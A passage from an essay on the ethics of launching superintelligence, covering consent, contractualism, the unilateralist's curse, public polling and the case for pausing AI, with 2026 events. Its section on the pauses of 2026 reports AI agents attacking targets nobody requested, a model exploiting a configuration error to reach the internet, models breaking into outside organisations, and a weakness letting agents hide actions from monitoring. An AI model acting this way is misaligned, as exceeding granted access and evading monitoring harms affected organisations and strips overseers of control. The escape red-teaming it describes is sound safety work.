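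The taxi case also doesn't separate consent from expected value, because jumping would be a terrible bet even if everyone agreed to it. Suppose instead that the passengers have swallowed poison, the antidote is across the canal, and waiting for the bridge would give each of them a 20 percent chance of dying. Jumping is now a much better bet than waiting, but if the driver has time, he should still ask the passengers first. If two say yes, one says no and nobody can get out, he can't respect everyone's choice.

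Medicine mostly avoids this problem because each patient can refuse her own operation. Häggström accepts that informed consent doesn't transfer easily to projects that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would stop every such project, but without vetoes some people would face a risk they hadn't agreed to. He therefore asks for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead*, he goes further and asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". No national election could provide that; Americans, for example, are only about 4 percent of the world's people.

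People would also need to know how many risks they were agreeing to. Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be dead after 35 releases.

### Bostrom's answer, and the deaths from waiting

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent and counts years of well-being instead of asking what people want. Häggström guesses that most people would be appalled to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they would refuse a risk of 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He says it would be paternalistic to reply that these people are confused about their real preferences, and he doesn't favour paternalism that could kill everyone.

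The complaint about consent is accurate, but the one about preferences is only partly fair. Bostrom's models allow for impatience and for a dislike of gambling with one's life. He also explains why people's stated preferences may differ from the interests he calculates. They may disagree about how dangerous the technology is, care about future generations, or misjudge what is good for them.

In reply to readers' comments, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it may be one component of a more plausible view. He added that a patient decides whether to have surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds, and that an analysis like this can inform a decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. His paper recommends no particular policy. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, since an informed voter would want to know the result.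 But Bostrom writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which a minister reading quickly could easily take as advice.

One can also reply to Häggström that nobody consented to the deaths that delay allows. If a successful launch would cure ageing, every year of waiting could mean tens of millions of deaths, and many of those people might have voted to go ahead.

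The usual answer is that imposing a risk differs from failing to remove one. A surgeon who respects a patient's refusal of treatment, for example, hasn't killed her. This distinction applies well to a company that decides not to launch, but less well to a ban, which stops willing people from building or using something that might save them. Suppose 55 percent of humanity wants to launch, and the rule requires 60 percent. The other 45 percent get their way, and some of the majority die waiting. Requiring a large majority therefore favours whichever outcome is the default. The best reason to make waiting the default is that a later vote can end the wait but can't undo an extinction, though that vote would come too late for anyone who dies before it.

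### Contractualism and risk

*Contractualism* is a moral theory about what people can justify to one another. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To decide what is reasonable, we compare objections one person at a time, so a million people's mild headaches can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

Comparing people's objections *ex post*, or by how things turned out, makes ordinary risks hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life and then dies when a careful driver hits him. Judged *ex post*, his objection to driving is much stronger than anyone's interest in getting to work quickly. Deaths like his are bound to happen in a large city, so on this view driving would be wrong. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save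 Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles that really avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks.

Most contractualists now judge risks at least partly by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*. For example, someone who could expect to gain from a rule that allows driving has no reasonable objection to it. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines the view as requiring us to satisfy the strongest individual claim, measured by a policy's expected value to each person.

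For an AI launch, this can lead to either caution or recklessness. In the earlier example, a grandmother has five years left and a granddaughter has 60. Suppose a successful launch would give each of them 20 more. At a 50 percent risk of death, launching gives the grandmother 12.5 expected years, a gain of 7.5, and the granddaughter 40, a loss of 20. If there are four such grandmothers for every granddaughter, launching increases total expected years. An ex ante contractualist would still refuse, because the granddaughter's claim is the strongest.

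Now suppose the risk is only 1 percent, and the launch would give another 20 years of life to a single patient who will otherwise die today. Everyone else has 40 years left on average and would lose 0.4 of a year in expectation. The patient's claim is by far the strongest, so the same theory favours launching, despite 80 million expected deaths.

Philosophers discuss a smaller case of the same kind. A hundred workers are in a field with a hidden mine that only one person, Z, can disarm. Disarming it will certainly give her pneumonia. If she refuses, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker's expected loss is only a tenth as bad as pneumonia, so Z can refuse, even though the total expected harm from refusing is ten times as great.

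Because of such implications, *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues for returning to the ex post approach. But that approach can also give the wrong answer about extinction. If we can't add up complaints, and we discount each one by the chance that someone will have it, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies counts for less than the near-certainty that traffic will kill one pedestrian.

Some people bear a risk without sharing the benefits. Jeb, an Amish farmer, rejects modern life but lives under a flight path, and falling debris kills him. A contractualist can reply that Jeb benefits from a society in which everyone may live as they choose, even if some choices impose small risks on others. That is a reasonable answer for falling debris, where the risk is tiny, but a poor one for someone who wants nothing from superintelligence and faces a 10 percent chance of dying because other people want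 it.

### Who gains from an early launch

People who agree about the danger may still have good reasons to want different launch dates. Under the launch rule, people with less time left to live want an earlier launch, and so do people with hard lives, who have less to lose. In Bostrom's example, where remaining life increases from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk rises from 33 percent to 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good.

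*Prioritarianism* is the view that the worse off someone is, the more it matters to benefit them. A prioritarian would give an extra hundred dollars to a poor person rather than a rich one even if both would gain equally from it. The view is therefore different from the idea that a poor person gets more out of the money.

Suppose the earlier example has equal numbers of grandmothers and granddaughters. Launching then adds to their total expected years if the risk is below 38 percent. If the grandmothers' years count three times because they have so few left, the limit rises to 52 percent. If the granddaughters' years count three times instead, because they have lived so little, it drops to 30 percent. Giving priority to the worse off can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on which group is considered worse off.

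Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years makes someone worse off. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. Only one dose is available, and he thinks the 10-year-old's claim to it is no stronger. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer. On this measure, giving priority to the worse off generally favours an earlier launch.

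Bostrom compares the lives people would have if nobody launched. But if a launch fails, the shortest lives are those of the children it kills. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out would give those children's deaths extra weight, which is a reason to wait.

People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich ones, but their life expectancy is so much lower that they still have fewer years left. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the poor also favours an earlier date. This assumes that the benefits reach them, and he leaves it to others to work out how countries would share the gains. Suppose a person with 40 years left would gain 20 more from a treatment. If she has only an even chance of getting it but faces the risk of extinction either way, her break-even risk drops from 33 percent to 20 percent.

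### When one optimist can decide for everyone

A developer can impose a risk on everyone while sincerely trying to help. Suppose a launch would in fact be disastrous, and each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one launches is 41 percent. With 20 developers it would be 88 percent. In general, if each of N developers has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one launches is:

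1 − (1 − p)^N

When many people can each take a risk on everyone's behalf, it takes only one who underestimates the harm for the risk to be taken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". Private firms also tend to adopt technology too fast because they ignore damage to others, but the curse is a separate problem that arises even if everyone cares only about the common good and nobody is biased.

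The figure of 41 percent holds only if the developers' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same safety argument, and that argument has a 10 percent chance of misleading them, the chance of a launch stays at 10 percent. AI companies share many methods and often hire each other's staff, so the true figure is probably between the two.

Developers could reduce the danger by sharing evidence and by each asking what it would mean if no one else thought the launch was safe. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse isn't a collective action problem for every kind of agent, since people who understand their situation can allow for it. Companies that stand to profit greatly from launching first may be less careful.

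In the example, if the five developers follow a majority vote, a disastrous launch goes ahead only if at least three of them are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.9 percent. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen developer decide for all five would cut the chance of a disastrous launch from 41 percent to 10 percent.

But a vote among developers leaves out almost everyone the launch would affect. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it may also be biased, because people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. For example, an engineer who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build probably doesn't run a company that is building it, and so wouldn't have a vote.

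Requiring unanimous consent creates the opposite problem. If each of five governments has a 10 percent chance of wrongly vetoing a good launch, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 percent. The UN Security Council has five permanent members, each with a veto. If all eight billion people had a veto, somebody would almost certainly block even an excellent project by mistake. This is another reason to require a majority rather than unanimity.

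Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. History is also weak evidence about extinction because, as with the colliders, only survivors can look back on it. A government could protect whistleblowers and still forbid a company to launch superintelligence on its own judgement.

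### What the public says

Recent surveys suggest that most Americans don't support the current pace of AI development. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In it, 64 percent thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. A longer analysis by the institute (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute campaigns on this issue, so results from other pollsters are a useful check.

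Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a poll of 1,509 US adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. The pollsters asked whether people supported a proposal by some experts for "a temporary pause" on building AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks". The pause would last until there was stricter regulation. About 67 percent were in favour, 16 percent were opposed and 17 percent weren't sure. The pollsters mentioned experts who want a pause but not experts who oppose one or what people might lose by waiting, so the poll may have overstated support.

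Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred speed. But the question was about AI in general, and people can support data-security rules without wanting to delay superintelligence.

More recent polls found similar views, but little support for a permanent ban. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll the following month, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los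 Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Bostrom's analysis implies that the young should want a later launch than the old. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. The Associated Press-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in a poll from May and June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Neither question was about when to launch superintelligence, and answers about today's AI may have more to do with jobs than with how long people expect to live.

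These results make it hard to claim that Americans have agreed to a race for superintelligence, but they don't show how much risk people would accept. Someone who wants AI "proven safe" might mean a risk below one in a million or might settle for 2 percent. To test Häggström's guess, a pollster would have to ask people in Lagos and Dhaka, as well as in Ohio, how much risk of death they would accept for a much longer life.

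## When a pause is justified

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI should slow down, but a popular pause can still do more harm than good. The case for pausing a dangerous technology has five premises:

1. The risk of going ahead now is too high.
2. The time gained will lower it.
3. Somebody can enforce the pause.
4. Somebody can end it.
5. The side effects don't cancel the gain.

Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and two more years of safety work would lower that to 7 percent. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of ruin each year, the pause makes humanity's survival more likely as long as its side effects add less than about three percentage points of risk. For people now alive, the limit is about half that, because the deaths a launch might have prevented in those two years offset about one and a half of the three points. A pause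 that some developers evade, or that never ends, can therefore be a mistake even if the danger is real and safety work reduces it.

### Four kinds of pause

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to step in if developers refused. A fixed-term pause is easy to check, but it ends on schedule even if nobody has made the technology safer.

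A pause can instead last until certain conditions are met. The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a narrower pause that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer and other developers would stop the relevant work and resume only once they had adequate precautions in place.

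A developer can also pause on its own for as long as its lead lasts, a kind of pause Bostrom finds relatively attractive.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nations should indefinitely ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. As Bostrom describes their plan, a team of genetically engineered geniuses might eventually help humanity build superintelligence safely. The ban makes sense given their belief that launching superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that ordinary safety work would hardly change that. On those assumptions, a two-year pause would only postpone the disaster by two years. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects it to fall has much less reason to want a ban.

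### Is the risk too high now?

Under the earlier launch rules, if safety work lowers the risk by a fifth each year, a pause is justified for the sake of people now alive until the risk falls to about 3 percent, and for the sake of humanity's survival until it falls to 0.45 percent. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, 10 percent, is above both thresholds. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent could still support a pause for the sake of humanity's survival, but not for the sake of people now alive.

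Those estimates cover all future advances in AI, though, and the models that companies are training this year may be fairly harmless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons to think the danger has come closer. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Humanity could recover from that, so his argument supports worry about an existential catastrophe only if the damage keeps growing as AI improves, which he expects unless developers add the necessary safeguards.

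A call for a pause can also come too soon. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that people go through a pointless early pause and then refuse a later one that matters. Another is that nobody listens, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility.

The 2023 letter calling for a pause is a partial test of whether an early call undermines later ones. No leading developer stopped, no catastrophe followed, and Amodei still thinks that pausing then "made little sense". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. The letter may have lost the cause some supporters, but it didn't make later calls useless.

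### What to do with the time

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that researchers wouldn't have known what to do with it. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend.

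This agrees with Bostrom's view that a late pause improves safety more than an early one. But both depend on safety research continuing while other work stops, and a pause might stop safety research too. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred consider a decades-long ban won by labour movements. Governments might also forbid alignment research, for fear that it would lead to systems that replace workers. Or the movements might learn to distinguish alignment research from work that makes systems more powerful, in which case alignment would improve while the most powerful systems did not advance. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, since a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful and easier to sell.

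Bostrom also warns of an *overhang*. If developers stop training large models but engineers keep improving chips and algorithms, the first models after the pause could be far more powerful than the last ones before it, and society would have no experience with anything in between. For example, if these improvements double the effective computing power a developer can get for the same budget every year, the first training run after a four-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it.

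The best reply is that a government could lift the pause gradually, by capping effective computing power at its old level and letting the cap double every six months. But the improvements would continue in the meantime, so the cap would take another four years to catch up with what developers could otherwise do. A four-year pause with a safe exit would therefore require eight years of restrictions. The alternative is to stop the improvements too, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares include algorithms in their ban, but this would require much more intrusive enforcement.

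### Who could enforce it?

Several of the fourteen failures Bostrom describes involve work continuing elsewhere. It might go underground or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries. If the pause exempts national security, work might move into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Under an international agreement, some countries might cheat, and others might start a conflict by accusing them of cheating.

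A pause that only some developers observe can be worse than no pause. Suppose a careful developer could launch now with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe or in two years with a 7 percent risk, while a reckless rival would launch with a 15 percent risk. If the careful developer pauses, the overall risk falls only if the rival has less than a 37.5 percent chance of launching first.

The natural reply is to make the rivals pause as well. Bostrom describes a modest version, in which the United States and China are about equally advanced and agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. That seems much more feasible than a worldwide ban on research, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. This approach works best for short pauses, because a dangerous system needs less computing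 power as algorithms improve. In Bostrom's extreme case, people could eventually run one on consumer hardware, which no inspector could find.

People who build AI systems doubt that anyone could enforce a pause at present. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 people from leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which would make a pause possible, but they don't ask for a pause itself. Their request is sensible even to someone who thinks the risk is low, because it would give governments an option they may never need to use.

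In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason applies only to a pause that authoritarian states don't join. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, his case depends on the other two reasons, and thezvi complains that he doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely.

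Amodei's own figures suggest that he needs China's cooperation. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies used up that lead, they would gain at most a year, the low end of the extra time he says would greatly reduce the risk. He also wants international coordination on safety and export controls on chips, which might lengthen the lead. China may find it hard to trust a partner that is trying to hold back its technology.

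### Ending a pause

A pause presented as temporary could become a permanent ban. In the opening example, suppose the chance of this is 5 percent and a permanent ban would destroy half the value of humanity's future. The expected loss is then about two and a half points, which offsets nearly all of the three-point gain.

How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who wanted it and why. Bostrom thinks that officials who impose one for practical reasons are less likely to let it become permanent than a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. Sterri and Skjelbred propose something close to such a movement, arguing that rapid job losses could unite workers around the world behind a ban on advanced AI research. They add that people who want the ban might even do best, in the short run, to let automation proceed quickly, though they admit that this is "at the very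 least, ethically dubious". A ban won this way would also be hard to lift once researchers made AI safe. Workers who supported it to keep their jobs would have no reason to end it, because safe AI would replace them too.

Conditions for resuming can have the same effect if they are too demanding. The 2025 statement requires broad scientific consensus, which may be decades away because AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk. Bostrom similarly argues that regulation permitting superintelligence only when it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that precise and sensible standards are difficult to write.

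A government could reduce the danger of an endless pause by making it expire unless the legislature votes to renew it. Supporters would then have to show at each vote that the risk is still too high and still falling. Bostrom thinks that competition would also probably prevent endless postponement, unless a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing. The danger is therefore greatest under central control, which is also the most effective way to enforce a pause.

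A pause can also end too abruptly. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that during a ban on deployment, investors might keep funding research while trying to turn the public against the ban. If the ban then collapsed, very capable systems would enter the economy all at once, without the gradual testing they would otherwise have had, and many more people would lose their jobs at the same time. This risk is particularly high when a ban stops only the use of a technology.

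### Side effects

To enforce a pause, governments might build a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Bostrom considers this a danger of a tightly enforced global ban in particular. The best reply is to give enforcers only the powers that a given pause requires. Inspectors who check large data centres for a year need far less power than an agency that must watch every capable programmer indefinitely. A race to develop the technology can also concentrate power, because the winner may control something that nobody else can resist.

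A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, some of which a better system might have helped to contain. It might cause a recession, and people who expect little growth may fight harder over what they have. If the rules are badly designed, companies might put their effort into paperwork that makes nobody safer. These are good reasons to prefer a pause that covers only the largest new systems and lets hospitals and businesses keep using the systems they already have.

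The remaining items on Bostrom's list are risks of campaigning for a pause. A campaign could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the race, turn some supporters violent, or provoke companies into uniting against it and marginalising their own safety researchers. The last fear looks overstated so far, because in 2026 the heads of the biggest companies joined the call for a slower pace, though they might not have done so without the Hugging Face attack. Bostrom also notes that a failed campaign can do some good, for example by winning money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

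The dangers on his long list don't simply add up, because some exclude each other. A call for a pause that everyone ignores can't lead to a permanent ban, and a pause that every country secretly violates hasn't created an all-powerful enforcer. He assigns no probabilities to the dangers and presents them as things that could go wrong, not as proof that pausing is a mistake.

### Three precedents from biology

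Biologists have halted dangerous work before, or asked others not to begin it:

| Case | What people halted or opposed | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Experiments that put certain toxin, drug-resistance or virus genes into bacteria | About seven months | Safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment |
| American gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | New federal money for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | About three years | A government procedure for reviewing such projects |
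| Mirror life, since 2024 | Any attempt to create mirror bacteria | Until there is strong evidence of safety | Too early to tell |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off some experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February, some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous ones yet. Governments relaxed the rules over the following years, as more experiments produced no sign of the feared diseases.

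The halt gave biologists time to agree on precautions. They learned little about the danger during the halt, but they did learn from the experiments they then did under those precautions. All five premises were plausible in this case. Few laboratories could do the work, the scientists who asked for the halt were leaders in the field, and they had already planned the meeting that would end it.

The halt in gain-of-function funding followed several accidents at American government laboratories. It covered only federal money, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. It lasted about five times as long as the recombinant DNA halt but resolved less. Officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and created a review procedure, but experts still disagreed about whether the research was worth doing. In 2025, the White House again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function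 research.

Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise them and that few natural predators could eat them, so they might spread and kill people, animals and plants. Nobody could yet make one, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade. They did not ask for limits on mirror-image molecules that might be useful as drugs. A halt is easiest to accept at this stage, before any company depends on the technology and while safer research can supply most of the benefits.

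Like these cases, AI requires rare skills and equipment, but far more money depends on it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. The molecular biologists who waited seven months in 1974 risked losing discoveries to colleagues, but those colleagues were waiting too. An AI company that pauses for that long may lose its lead to a competitor that keeps working.

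### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments during the pause. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found and barred internet access before training resumed on 1 October.

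This is good evidence that a leading developer can stop in the middle of a race to repair a specific fault, but weaker evidence that the repairs were enough. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. Three weeks after it did, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a review from earlier in the year that had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

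In November, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security around the model (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He said that no specific incident had prompted it, although Anthropic's own models had broken into outside organisations earlier in the year. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

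Anthropic therefore had a use for the time, but repairing security flaws is better understood than alignment, and progress on one doesn't imply progress on the other. The pause was also partial, because smaller-scale research continued. Six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had written would make a great difference. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Neither company's pause shows that the industry could stop together, or that one developer could stop for long.

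The American government has not made anyone stop. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown, and notes that the White House doesn't want to lose its lead over China. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

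Amodei's second essay asks Congress for both. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains his proposed speed limit, under which a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next one, except through safety work. If a new generation of models takes nine months to develop, a 90-day wait stretches that to a year. If AI speeds up research until a generation takes one month, the same wait stretches that to four months, so there are three new generations a year instead of twelve. The limit would therefore slow runaway progress a great deal but ordinary progress only a little. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Anthropic now observes a 14-day wait of its own, which would still allow about eight generations a year if each took one month to develop.

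Amodei would also let an agency block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. For the company affected, that would be a pause with conditions for resuming. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman make a similar proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Ya Libnan reports that developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The main difference between these proposals and a call to pause now is when the halt would begin. Amodei's essay gives no values for its thresholds, so it is unclear whether his proposal would stop the models that companies are training today.

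Some critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and argues against letting the industry police itself. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough, and his rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, which answers much of Sacks's complaint. Neither point answers the technology entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who could shut a company down. This is a smaller-scale version of Bostrom's worry about enforcement.

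Any of these rules would need outsiders who can check whether a company has stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to thezvi, the companies have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only part of a company's computing can't rule out a training run in the rest.
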